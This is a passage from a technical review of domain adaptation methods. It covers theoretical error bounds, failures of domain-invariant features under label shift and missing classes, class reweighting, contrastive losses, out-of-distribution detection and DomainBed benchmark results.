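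The proof starts from the target error, which is the average difference between $h$ and $f_T$ on target data. Measuring that difference on source data instead changes it by at most $\tilde d$, provided the class of functions used to define $\tilde d$ includes $f_T$. Replacing $f_T$ with $f_S$ then adds at most $\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|$, and the remaining term is the source error. Reversing the two steps gives the version with $\mathbb{E}_T$.

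For the shifted features, if a classifier has no source error, the first two terms of the bound are 0 and the third is 1, so the bound equals the target error of 1.

The third term disappears only if the two domains' labelling rules agree on the features, which are what the classifier receives. Covariate shift guarantees only that the rules agree on the inputs, so it does not by itself justify aligning the domains. In the example, one rule was right for all the inputs in both domains, and the feature extractor created the conflict. Computing the third term also requires target labels, so researchers cannot measure it, just as they cannot measure $\beta$.

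### When class proportions differ

The reversal depends on an unlucky choice of map. When the class proportions differ between domains, every perfectly invariant map does some damage. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the joint error using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is at most 1 with logarithms to base 2. Its square root $d_{JS}$ is a true distance, so going through an intermediate distribution never makes the path shorter. The bound is

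$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2,$$

where $Y$ stands for the true classes and $Z$ for the features, and the first distance must be at least as large as the second. The derivation for two classes takes four steps.

1. The classifier computes its predictions $\hat Y$ from the features, and processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distance between the predictions in the two domains is therefore at most $d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$.
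2. Within one domain, the share of examples predicted as class 1 differs from the true share by at most the error rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between $Y$ and $\hat Y$ is no larger than this difference, so $d_{JS}(Y,\hat Y)\le\sqrt{\epsilon}$.
3. Going from $Y_S$ to $\hat Y_S$, then to $\hat Y_T$ and finally to $Y_T$ gives $d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le\sqrt{\epsilon_S}+d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{\epsilon_T}$.
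4. Since $(\sqrt{\epsilon_S}+\sqrt{\epsilon_T})^2\le 2(\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T)$, rearranging and squaring gives the bound.

Suppose the classes are split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target. The average distribution, 70/30, has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and the source and target distributions have entropies of 1 and 0.469 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between source and target labels is $0.881-(1+0.469)/2=0.147$. With perfectly invariant features, the joint error is at least half of this, or about 0.073.

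A simpler argument gives a much higher figure. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, developed it for a problem in which the domains are groups of people and the aim is to treat the groups alike. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. Let $q$ be the share of examples that the classifier assigns to the more common target class. This share is 0.5 in reality in the source and 0.9 in the target, so the classifier must get at least $|0.5-q|$ of the source examples and $|0.9-q|$ of the target examples wrong. Whatever the value of $q$,

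$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;|0.5-q|+|0.9-q|\;\ge\;0.4 .$$

This is more than five times the other figure. A classifier that makes no errors on the source domain must misclassify at least 40% of the target domain.

The damage is even greater under pure label shift, where each class looks the same in both domains. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the feature distributions of the two classes, the source features follow $0.5p_1+0.5p_0$ and the target features follow $0.9p_1+0.1p_0$. These mixtures are equal only if $p_1=p_0$, in which case the features contain no information about the class. The best classifier then assigns every example to the common class, for a joint error of 0.6. Training without alignment could have reached zero if the classes were separable. With alignment, a joint error of 0.4 is possible only if the inputs reveal their domain, because the extractor must give four ninths of the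 common class the other class's features in the target but not in the source.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the same proportions and states that the target accuracy can be at most 20%. The counting argument does not support that figure, because it allows 60% for a classifier with no source errors. Assigning everything to the common class gives 90% on the target but only 50% on the source.

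Real features are never perfectly invariant, and Zhao and Gordon show that the floor then falls from 0.4 to $0.4-d_{TV}$. Here $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two domains' feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A classifier that is perfect in both domains therefore needs a $d_{TV}$ of at least 0.4. With equal numbers of examples from each domain, the best discriminator would then identify the domain at least 70% of the time. Chance-level accuracy from a good discriminator is therefore a warning that the classifier will make errors in at least one domain.

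They tested the trade-off on the Adult census records, predicting whether a person earned at least \$50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Raising the weight of the adversarial loss to 50 cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much from 0.189 to 0.028, but raised the sum of the error rates for the two groups from 0.275 to 0.360. A weight of 5 achieved most of the same reduction with a much smaller increase in error, giving a gap of 0.032 and an error sum of 0.295. The theoretical minimum for the error sum at that weight was 0.165, so something other than the theorem's bound was limiting the classifier.

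The two lower bounds also miss some failures. In the example with reversed labels, the classes are split 50/50 in both domains, so both bounds allow a joint error of zero, but the actual joint error is 1.

### Digit experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect on three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs. They trained DANN on four pairs of source and target and tracked its accuracy on both. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. The lower bound would lead us to expect this decline, because the three collections have different class proportions.

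They then exaggerated the difference. In one experiment they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept USPS complete. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. The decline, averaged over five runs, was stronger in both experiments.

Overfitting to the source could also explain the decline in target accuracy. In the original DANN experiments on photographs of office objects, target accuracy also fell late in training, and it fell further without the discriminator. Zhao and colleagues show the accuracy of a network without adaptation only as a single level, rather than over the course of training, so their curves cannot separate the two causes. The stronger decline with unbalanced classes favours their explanation but does not rule out some overfitting.

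The original DANN paper reports a failure with MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, where DANN could not improve on the roughly 25% accuracy of a network trained on MNIST alone. In the opposite direction, DANN raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%. Class proportions can't explain the difference, because the lower bound is the same in both directions. The more likely reason is that SVHN is far more varied. A network trained on SVHN already produced overlapping features for the two datasets, whereas one trained on MNIST kept them well apart, so DANN had much more to align and little information about which digits belonged together.

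### Lost information and uncovered regions

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reached similar conclusions independently. Their main example has two numbers as input, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and 1. In both domains, the class is 1 when $x_2$ is positive. In the source, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have opposite signs, and in the target they always have the same sign.

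Suppose the feature extractor can keep only one of the two numbers, $x_1$ or $x_2$. Each on its own is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 in both domains, so either choice gives perfectly invariant features. Either also allows perfect classification of the source, where one rule predicts class 1 when $x_1$ is negative and the other predicts it when $x_2$ is positive. On the target, the rule based on $x_2$ makes no errors, but the rule based on $x_1$ is always wrong.

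This is a case of covariate shift, because the relation between the full input and the class never changes. The conflict arises when the extractor discards $x_2$. For a feature value $z$, the probability of class 1 is an average over the inputs that the extractor maps to $z$, weighted by how common each input is. These weights differ between domains, so the average can differ too, even though the probability for each input is the same. An invertible extractor avoids this because it maps only one input to each feature value, but it also keeps everything that distinguishes the domains. Johansson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the network must also approximately reconstruct its input.

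Their other objection is that equal distributions are more than transfer requires. If the source contains enough examples of everything that occurs in the target, it does not matter that the frequencies differ. They replace the divergence with a measure of coverage:

$$\epsilon_T\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell(z)\big]\;+\;d_{\text{supp}}\;+\;\eta .$$

The first term is the source error $\ell$ with each example weighted by $w(z)$. This weight is the target density divided by the source density where the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The second term, $d_{\text{supp}}$, adds up how far the target's probability exceeds the source's where source examples are too scarce. The third, $\eta$, is the extra target error caused by discarding information, and it cannot be estimated without target labels.

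Johansson and colleagues show the difference with two pairs of distributions. The source covers the whole target in the first pair but not in the second. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure for alignment, is larger for the first pair, even though only that pair guarantees that the target can be learned. The coverage measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

One experiment used all of MNIST as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. When the target was also MNIST, the source covered everything in it, and DANN became steadily worse as digits were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, which places the digits on photographic backgrounds, DANN helped when few digits were missing but ended up no better than training on the source alone as more were removed.

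Johansson and colleagues froze DANN's features, trained a new classifier on them with target labels, and came close to the accuracy of a network trained entirely on the target. The features still separated the target classes, so the source classifier failed mainly because target examples lay on the wrong side of its decision boundaries, not because the features had discarded information.

These results describe possible failures, not typical ones, as MNIST-M also shows. Its colour images never occur in MNIST, so the source covers none of the target. Yet earlier studies had reached more than 80% accuracy with unlabelled MNIST-M images, compared with a little over 55% without them and more than 95% with labels. A useful invariant representation evidently exists for this pair, and training often finds something close to it.

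### Matching features within each class

The obvious fix is to match the domains one class at a time. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes work that does this, assuming that $p(z\mid y)$ can be the same in every domain. A classifier on these features can predict different class proportions in different domains, so the argument that led to a joint error of 0.4 no longer applies.

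Arjovsky and colleagues show in an appendix that this condition can still rule out the best available features. In their counterexample, the input takes a limited number of values, the class is a fixed function of the input with some labels flipped at random, and only the frequencies of the inputs change between domains. The best rule is the same in both domains. But no informative features have the same distribution within each class in both domains, except under coincidental combinations of frequencies.

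In the simplest version, an input $x$ is 0 or 1, and the class equals $x$ in 90% of cases. The input is 1 half the time in the source and 80% of the time in the target. Predicting that the class equals $x$ gives a 10% error in both domains.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class-1 examples with $x=1$ | 90% | 97% |
| Share of class-0 examples with $x=1$ | 10% | 31% |

Class-0 examples with $x=1$ are mislabelled exceptions, and the target has more of them only because $x=1$ is more common there. A discriminator that sees only class-0 examples could use this difference to tell the domains apart. Removing the difference completely would require giving both values of $x$ the same features, which would leave the classifier with no information to separate the classes.

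The counterexample depends on noisy labels. If the class always equalled $x$, each class would contain only one value of $x$ and the features would match exactly. With 1% of labels flipped, the shares in the second row would be 1% and about 4%, so this little noise creates only mild pressure. The objection is most serious when the input leaves real doubt about the class, as with the offensive sentences on which annotators disagree.

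Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example in which the cause of the outcome varies more in one domain than in another. The cause is the only reliable predictor, but training for invariance would remove it because its distribution changes between domains.

### Reweighting the classes

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, accept the lower bound and extend it to any number of classes and to CDAN. Their answer is to change what training aligns. They call their assumption generalized label shift, meaning that some features exist for which

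$$p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class } y .$$

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in the source and target domains, which is unrealistic when the source is computer graphics and the target is photographs. Assuming this only of the features is much weaker, and it is compatible with a perfect classifier when the labels contain no noise.

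If the condition is met, the classifier has the same error rate on a given class in both domains. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_0$ for the two classes and the proportions used earlier, the joint error is $(0.5+0.9)e_1+(0.5+0.1)e_0$, which is at most twice the larger rate. A classifier that gets no more than 5% of either class wrong in the source therefore has a joint error of at most 10%, compared with at least 40% under perfect overall invariance.

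Without target labels, training cannot match the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source sample with label $y$ by $w_y=p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. In the example, the weight is 1.8 for the class that is common in the target and 0.2 for the other. The weighted source then has the same class proportions as the target, and DANN aligns the target with it.

The weights come from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose it is right on 90% of each class. On the target, it will assign $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of examples to the common class, which understates the true 90%. But its mistakes on the source are known, and they show how to correct the figure:

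$$0.45\,w_1+0.05\,w_0=0.82,\qquad 0.05\,w_1+0.45\,w_0=0.18 .$$

Each coefficient is the share of source examples with a given prediction and true class. Solving gives the correct weights, $w_1=1.8$ and $w_0=0.2$. In practice, the program finds the best-fitting nonnegative weights after each pass through the data and averages them with the previous ones.

To test the method, Tachet des Combes and colleagues discarded 70% of the source examples in half the classes. In the table, VisDA has computer-generated images as its source and photographs as its target, and Office-31 contains images of office objects from three domains.

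| Data with unbalanced source classes | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN | With true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-31 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| OfficeHome | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Plain DANN did worse than no adaptation on five of the six Office-31 pairs. Reweighting raised DANN's average by 5.8 to 9.3 percentage points, which brought it within about 2 to 3 points of the result with the true class proportions. On the original, nearly balanced data, reweighting added only 1.2 to 2.7 points. Across 100 further digit tasks with different class proportions, reweighted DANN beat plain DANN every time, and the gain was larger when the proportions differed more. Reweighting helped CDAN less, adding 5.0 points on the unbalanced digits compared with 9.3 for DANN.

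In an ablation on the unbalanced digits using the true proportions, weighting only the discriminator's loss gave 94.4%, compared with 84.5% for weighting only the classification loss. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from correcting the alignment.

These figures are the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, which nobody could identify without target labels. Reporting the best accuracy probably understates the advantage of reweighting, because DANN's accuracy on the unbalanced digits fell after a few passes through the data while the reweighted version kept improving. This comparison also helps explain the decline that Zhao and colleagues saw. Overfitting should have affected both versions, so the mismatch in class proportions looks like the main cause, at least when the imbalance is large.

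The method assumes more than generalized label shift. Every class must occur in the source, and the equations, which depend on the classifier's mistakes, must have a unique solution. Matching the weighted features guarantees a match within each class only if each class forms a separate cluster that occupies the same region in both domains. The example with reversed labels violates this last condition. Its class proportions are equal, so the correct weights are both 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

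The estimate can also preserve an existing misalignment. Suppose DANN has already aligned the 90/10 target perfectly with the 50/50 source, and the classifier makes no source errors. The classifier will assign half of the target to each class, and the equations will return weights of 1, meaning no correction. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights are stable once training has converged, but not that they are correct. Starting from a classifier that works reasonably well on the target makes this failure less likely.

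Later theory has kept the same basic approach. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) again proves that invariant features alone are prone to error when class proportions differ, and combines them with a correction for the proportions. These methods estimate the proportions from unlabelled target data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues left domain generalization, where there is no target data, to future work.

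### Which failures the contrastive loss repairs

When every domain in the alignment has labels, the supervised contrastive loss prevents reversal. Suppose both domains in Zhao and colleagues' example were labelled sources, and the network had gathered the features at two opposite points, with each class in one domain sharing a point with the other class in the other domain. Half of an anchor's positives would then lie at the opposite point. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss would be about 10 higher than if the classes were correctly aligned, so it would heavily penalise the reversal.

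The classification loss would also penalise crossed classes, though, because a single classifier is then wrong on half of the pooled data, whatever it predicts. ERM and DANN would therefore also avoid the crossed arrangement if both domains had labels. The contrastive loss pulls matching examples together more directly, which may speed up training or fix cases that the classifier leaves uncorrected.

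The lower bounds apply to any invariant features, however the network learned them, so adding a contrastive loss cannot remove the error that a successful discriminator causes. Unequal class proportions among the sources are a separate problem, which balanced batches avoid, as in the joint training step described earlier.

Label noise does less harm to the contrastive loss than to exact matching within each class. In the example where the class equals $x$ in 90% of cases, the loss is lower when the two values of $x$ have somewhat different features than when they have the same features. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the useful feature that exact matching would discard.

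When the target has no labels, however, the supervised contrastive loss contains no target examples. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the source features are identical under the shift and the reflection. The classification loss, the contrastive loss and the discriminator's loss each have the same value under both maps. The full joint objective is therefore also the same, although one map gives a target error of 100% and the other gives zero.

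Using the classifier's predictions as substitute labels for the target does not help here, because after the shift the classifier confidently assigns every target example to the wrong class. A contrastive loss based on those labels would pull the examples more tightly into the wrong clusters. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that errors from badly calibrated predicted labels can accumulate. Even one correctly labelled target example per class would expose the reversal, which is consistent with how much a few target labels help in many adaptation problems.

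When the target is unseen, the main safeguard is more varied sources. In the example of Johansson and colleagues, no loss computed on the one source can show that $x_1$ is the wrong number to keep. A second labelled source in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign would expose the mistake under either ERM or the contrastive loss. In the text detector example, if none of the five generators writes in the dry style that some people use, training can align all five perfectly and form tight clusters for human and machine articles, while the detector still associates dry prose with human authors. If the sixth generator writes in that style, its articles will fall in the human cluster.

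## Classes missing from some domains, and inputs from outside all of them

Most methods described so far assume that every source domain contains every class, in reasonable numbers, and that every input the model receives belongs to one of those classes. Real data often break these assumptions. For instance, a rare disease may appear in only one hospital's data, or a classifier of tissue samples may receive a chest X-ray by mistake. Training for invariance can then remove information the model needs.

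### Classes found in only one source domain

Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, call a class domain-linked if it occurs in exactly one source domain and domain-shared if it occurs in at least two. If only the sketches in PACS included horses, any feature that detects horses would also identify the sketch domain, so a single discriminator would penalize it, as Kaai (2024) points out in *Addressing Data Scarcity in Domain Generalization for Computer Vision Applications*. This is an extreme version of the unequal pneumonia rates in the X-ray data. The reversed gradient would push the horses' features towards those of photographs and paintings of other things. A separate discriminator for horses would avoid the penalty, but it would have nothing to align because all its examples would come from one domain.

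The supervised contrastive loss has no cross-domain positives for the horses, whatever the batches contain. Only negatives from the same domain help, such as sketched dogs, which differ from the horses in shape but not in style.

Kaai gives two theoretical reasons why linked classes generalize worse. First, these classes usually have fewer examples, which loosens the error bound. Second, methods without target data use the divergence between source domains as a stand-in for the divergence from the target. For a linked class, this compares one domain with itself, so the divergence is zero for every feature extractor.

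The proposed remedy, FOND, tries to learn invariant features from the shared classes and carry them over to the linked ones. Its objective is

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{con}}+\lambda_2\,\big|L_{\text{linked}}-L_{\text{shared}}\big|,$$

where the last term, which Kaai and colleagues call a fairness term, is the gap between the average classification losses of the two groups. The contrastive loss for anchor $i$ is

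$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{a_{ip}\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The weight $a_{ip}$ can exceed 1 for positives from another domain, and $b_{ij}$ can exceed 1 for negatives from the anchor's own domain. Raising $b_{ij}$ makes the sketched dog count for more. But $a_{ip}$ has no effect on training in the published formula, because the logarithm turns it into a separate constant, $\log a_{ip}$, which has no gradient.

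The fairness term in effect gives more weight to whichever group of classes has the larger loss. If linked classes make up 20% of a batch and have the larger loss, a $\lambda_2$ of 0.5 raises their weight from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers that of the shared classes from 0.8 to 0.3. But the losses are computed on source data, where a linked class may be easy to recognise by its domain. If the linked classes have the smaller loss, the term lowers their weight instead.

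Kaai and colleagues tested FOND with a ResNet-18 network on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines four photo collections and has five classes. About a third of the classes were shared in one setting, and most were shared in the other. Each shared class occurred in two of the three source domains. The table gives accuracy on the linked classes in the left-out domain, taken from Kaai's later thesis. CORAL aligns domains by matching the variances and correlations of their features.

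| Shared classes | Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | ERM | 50.7% | 36.5% | 38.5% |
| About a third | CORAL | 45.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| About a third | FOND without fairness term | 48.5% | 35.3% | 40.6% |
| About a third | FOND | 48.0% | 35.3% | 40.3% |
| Most | ERM | 51.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Most | CORAL | 49.8% | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| Most | FOND without fairness term | 51.7% | 17.5% | 40.8% |
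| Most | FOND | 72.1% | 19.1% | 40.6% |

When most classes were shared, FOND beat ERM on all three datasets, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. VLCS, which has a single linked class in that setting, accounts for 6.8 of those points. The gain on that class disappears without the fairness term, and Kaai and colleagues note that it came with worse performance on the shared classes. On PACS, ERM scored 14.7%, about what guessing among seven classes would give. FOND reached 19.1%, but the best competing method reached 17.9%.

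These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaai and colleagues tried five random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the highest linked-class accuracy on the left-out domains, which are the test data. An ablation gives an idea of how noisy the figures are, since adding only the weight $a_{ip}$ to the contrastive loss changed accuracy on VLCS from 51.3% to 44.0%. If the code follows the published formula, this weight cannot affect training, so the whole difference comes from random variation and the choice of settings.

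FOND appears to need enough shared classes to learn from. Kaai compared accuracy on the same linked classes in two settings, and FOND did better on VLCS and PACS in the setting with more shared classes. On OfficeHome, every method's accuracy fell with more shared classes. Kaai attributes this to training giving priority to the larger group of shared classes, since 25 more classes had become shared there, compared with two in each of the other datasets.

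The experiments do not include DANN, so they do not directly test whether a discriminator harms linked classes. CORAL is the closest substitute. It did worse than ERM on VLCS and PACS in both settings, as the argument predicts, but better on OfficeHome.

### Unequal numbers of examples

Even if every class occurs in every domain, the number of examples per class may be very unequal. The lower bound under label shift implies that perfectly invariant features then cause errors. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how this might happen. If pneumonia is the most common condition at one hospital and an enlarged heart is the most common at another, matching the hospitals' overall feature distributions can match the features of pneumonia with those of an enlarged heart.

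They illustrated this on PACS by making the most common class in one source domain rare in another, with a ratio of 400 to 1. The imbalance lowered the AUROC on validation data, and aligning the domains lowered it further. The two domains' features were about as far apart as their most common classes, which suggests that these classes dominated the alignment.

Unequal domain sizes may also cause problems. In another test, the three source domains supplied 100, 20 and 4 images per class. The smallest domain had the highest loss, and its features lay closer to those of the largest than when every domain supplied 10 per class. Cao and colleagues conclude that the large domain had absorbed the small one. However, cutting the small domain from 10 images per class to 4 would probably have raised its loss anyway.

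Their method, negatives-dominant contrastive learning, compares the model's predicted class probabilities instead of its features. It also reverses the usual contrastive loss by measuring how much of the anchor's total dissimilarity to other examples comes from negatives. Let $D_P$ be the sum of $1-s$ over the anchor's positives and $D_N$ the same sum over its negatives. The loss simplifies to

$$L_i=\log|N(i)|+\log\Big(1+\frac{D_P}{D_N}\Big),$$

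where $|N(i)|$ is the number of negatives. Its gradient pulls the anchor towards each positive with a weight of $1/(D_P+D_N)$ and pushes it away from each negative with that weight multiplied by $D_P/D_N$.

In the earlier example, a GPT-2 anchor had similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to two machine-written articles and 0.6 to a human one. Under the standard loss, the push away from the human article was a tenth as strong as the pull towards the GROVER article. If the predictions had these similarities, $D_P$ would be 0.8 and $D_N$ 0.4, so the push would be twice as strong as the pull towards either machine article.

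The aim is to protect rare classes, because their examples have few positives and many negatives, and nearby common classes tend to spread into their region of feature space. The ratio of the total push away from negatives to the total pull towards positives equals the average dissimilarity of the positives divided by that of the negatives, so it does not depend on the number of either. An anchor surrounded by negatives therefore gets a strong push, however rare its class.

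Cao and colleagues' gradient gives every negative of an anchor the same factor, although they also state that the loss emphasises the closest negatives. The emphasis on difficult cases within a class comes from extra negatives, made by blending uncertain examples of the class with examples of other classes that the model nearly mistakes for it. The method creates more of these for rarer classes. Two further terms give more weight to hard examples within each class and align each class's average prediction across domains. Averaging before aligning prevents large domains from dominating.

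The table compares versions of the method on OfficeHome with a ResNet-50 network. In the first setting, the same classes are rare in every domain, and the most common class has about 70 times as many examples as the rarest. In the second setting, each domain has its own rare classes, and the largest domain is 7 to 14 times the size of the smallest.

| Training | Same rare classes: all | Same rare classes: rare only | Different rare classes: all | Different rare classes: rare only |
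|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1% | 25.4% | 52.3% | 42.9% |
| With standard supervised contrastive loss | 47.3% | 26.7% | 53.1% | 43.7% |
| With negatives-dominant loss | 49.0% | 30.5% | 55.7% | 47.6% |
| With negatives-dominant loss, no blended negatives | 48.6% | 27.9% | 54.5% | 45.3% |

Replacing the standard loss with the new one raised accuracy on rare classes by almost 4 points in both settings. When the same classes were rare in every domain, accuracy on the common classes fell from 76.1% to 71.6%. In that setting, balanced softmax, a well-known correction for class frequencies in the classifier's output, did better on the rare classes (33.0%) without any contrastive loss. It reached only 44.4% when the rare classes differed between domains, so the new loss is more useful there. Cao and colleagues chose their models on balanced validation data from the source domains, which makes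 these results more trustworthy than FOND's.

The method had the highest average accuracy in both settings but not the most invariant features. When the same classes were rare in every domain, a competing method that adjusts the features directly left less than half as much difference between the source domains, but it was less accurate.

Adversarial training can still help when classes are imbalanced. In a milder setting, where the most common class still had at least ten times as many examples as the rarest, DANN beat ERM on the rare classes, by 62.8% to 58.6% on VLCS and 76.1% to 71.5% on PACS. This is consistent with the lower bound, which is weaker for features that are only partly invariant.

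### Inputs that belong to no known domain

A deployed model should also flag inputs it isn't equipped to classify, a task called out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unusual each input is, often using the classifier's confidence or the input's distance from the training examples in feature space. Both kinds of score depend on what information the features retain.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that ordinary supervised training on a single domain discards the information needed. Suppose a network learns to tell types of colon tissue apart. The fact that an image shows stained tissue is the same for all the training images, so it does not help to predict the class. Their theorem splits the input into two independent parts, $x_d$, which identifies the domain, and $x_y$, which determines the class. Training then seeks features $z$ that minimize

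$$I(x_d,x_y;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where the first term is the information that the features keep about the input, the second is what they reveal about the class $y$, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Since $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, the first term is at least $I(x_d;z)+I(x_y;z)$. Keeping information about $x_d$ raises this cost without improving the prediction, so the best features have $I(x_d;z)=0$.

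Real networks do not compress their inputs this strictly, and the theorem concerns the training distribution. It shows that training does not reward the network for representing the domain, but it does not determine what features the network will produce for an unfamiliar image.

The experiments used 11 datasets that each cover a narrow subject, such as colon tissue, satellite images or food. Yang and colleagues left a third of the classes out of training and tested whether a detector flagged images from these classes and from other domains, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The detector scores each image by its distance to nearby training images. The table gives the false alarm rate, averaged over ten datasets. This is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

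| Features | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains | Other domains, with domain filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not trained further | 79.7% | 0.9% | not applicable |
| DINOv2, trained on the dataset | 61.9% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 64.4% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive loss | 61.5% | 32.9% | 3.2% |

DINOv2 is an image network pretrained without labels on very varied pictures. The first two rows are the most informative because they compare the same network before and after supervised training on a narrow dataset. This training made unseen classes easier to detect but raised the false alarm rate for other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%. The supervised contrastive loss did not prevent this problem. Its false alarm rate was higher than that of cross-entropy, but this does not show that it is worse, because the ResNet-50 trained with it started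 from scratch and the one trained with cross-entropy was pretrained.

A low-confidence warning can fail even on images that look nothing like the training data. For the colon-tissue classifier, the false alarm rate was 38.2% for handwritten digits and 96.1% for photographs of textures, but 3.3% for chest X-rays. In the satellite image task, low confidence identified unseen types of land more reliably than it identified images from other domains.

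The collapse is only partial, however. With the cross-entropy ResNet-50, a score based on confidence had an average false alarm rate of 38.9% for other domains, while a score that compares distances with the spread of the training features lowered this to 16.2%. Some information about the domain must therefore survive in the features, even where the predicted probabilities do not reveal it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the mutual information directly, and that a detector may fail to use information that the features contain.

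To remedy this, they keep a second, unaltered network for detection. The domain filter measures each input's distance from the training images in the original DINOv2 features and rejects inputs that are farther away than 99% of the training images. The remaining inputs go to an ordinary detector that uses the trained classifier's features. In the table, this reduced false alarms for other domains to about 3% and changed the results for unseen classes by at most a few points.

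The filter's false alarm rate was still 52.5% on a collection of rock photographs. Unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, had made the threshold too loose. Resetting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images lowered the rate to 27.9%.

Yang and colleagues did not test adversarial training, so the following points about domain-invariant features are inferences. Training against a discriminator removes differences between the known sources from the features. If hospitals use different stains, the features stop encoding stain colour, and an unfamiliar stain from a new hospital may then go unnoticed. Adversarial training does not directly remove what all the sources share, such as the presence of tissue in every image, because shared information does not help to tell the sources apart. But ordinary training does little to preserve that information either.

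The conflict is sharper in domain adaptation. If the target features have exactly the same distribution as the source features, any score computed from them also has the same distribution in both domains, so a detector using that score to tell target inputs from source inputs has an AUROC of 0.5. This is harmless if the classifier works on the target. In the example with reversed labels, however, the classifier would be wrong on every target input, and no detector using its features could give a warning. A separate network like the one in the domain filter would avoid this problem, because the invariance loss doesn't change that network's features.

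## Results on image benchmarks

The inventors of a method usually run the experiments comparing it with its rivals, and they have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. When other researchers repeated many of these comparisons on image data with equal tuning for every method, most gains over ERM shrank or disappeared, and DANN often did worse than ERM.

### DomainBed

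The best-known test of this kind is DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They ran ERM and thirteen competing methods on seven image datasets. For each method and each left-out domain, they trained one model with each of 20 random combinations of settings and kept the model that looked best. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 58,000 models in all. On all but the two digit datasets, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

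The table gives accuracy on the held-out domain, with settings chosen using only source data. CORAL had the highest average accuracy of the fourteen methods.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | DANN | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How colour relates to the digit's class | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.5% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
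| PACS | Image style | 85.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| OfficeHome | Image style | 66.5% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 46.1% | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | Image style | 40.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Average | | 66.6% | 66.1% | 67.5% |

DANN beat ERM on VLCS and Terra Incognita and lost on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. The Terra Incognita result is weak evidence, because ERM's score there has a standard error of 1.8 points. The DomainNet result is much more reliable, with standard errors of 0.1. The first version of the study, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in July 2020, had slightly different scores, but DANN was ahead on the same two datasets and behind on the same three.

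Average scores can hide larger differences on individual domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the DomainBed scores for each left-out domain. On PACS, DANN scored higher than ERM on art paintings (86.4% against 84.7%) but much lower on sketches (73.5% against 79.3%), which account for about three quarters of its overall deficit on that dataset.

A version of DANN that matches the domains class by class did no better, averaging 65.6%. CORAL beat ERM by 0.9 points, but no method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

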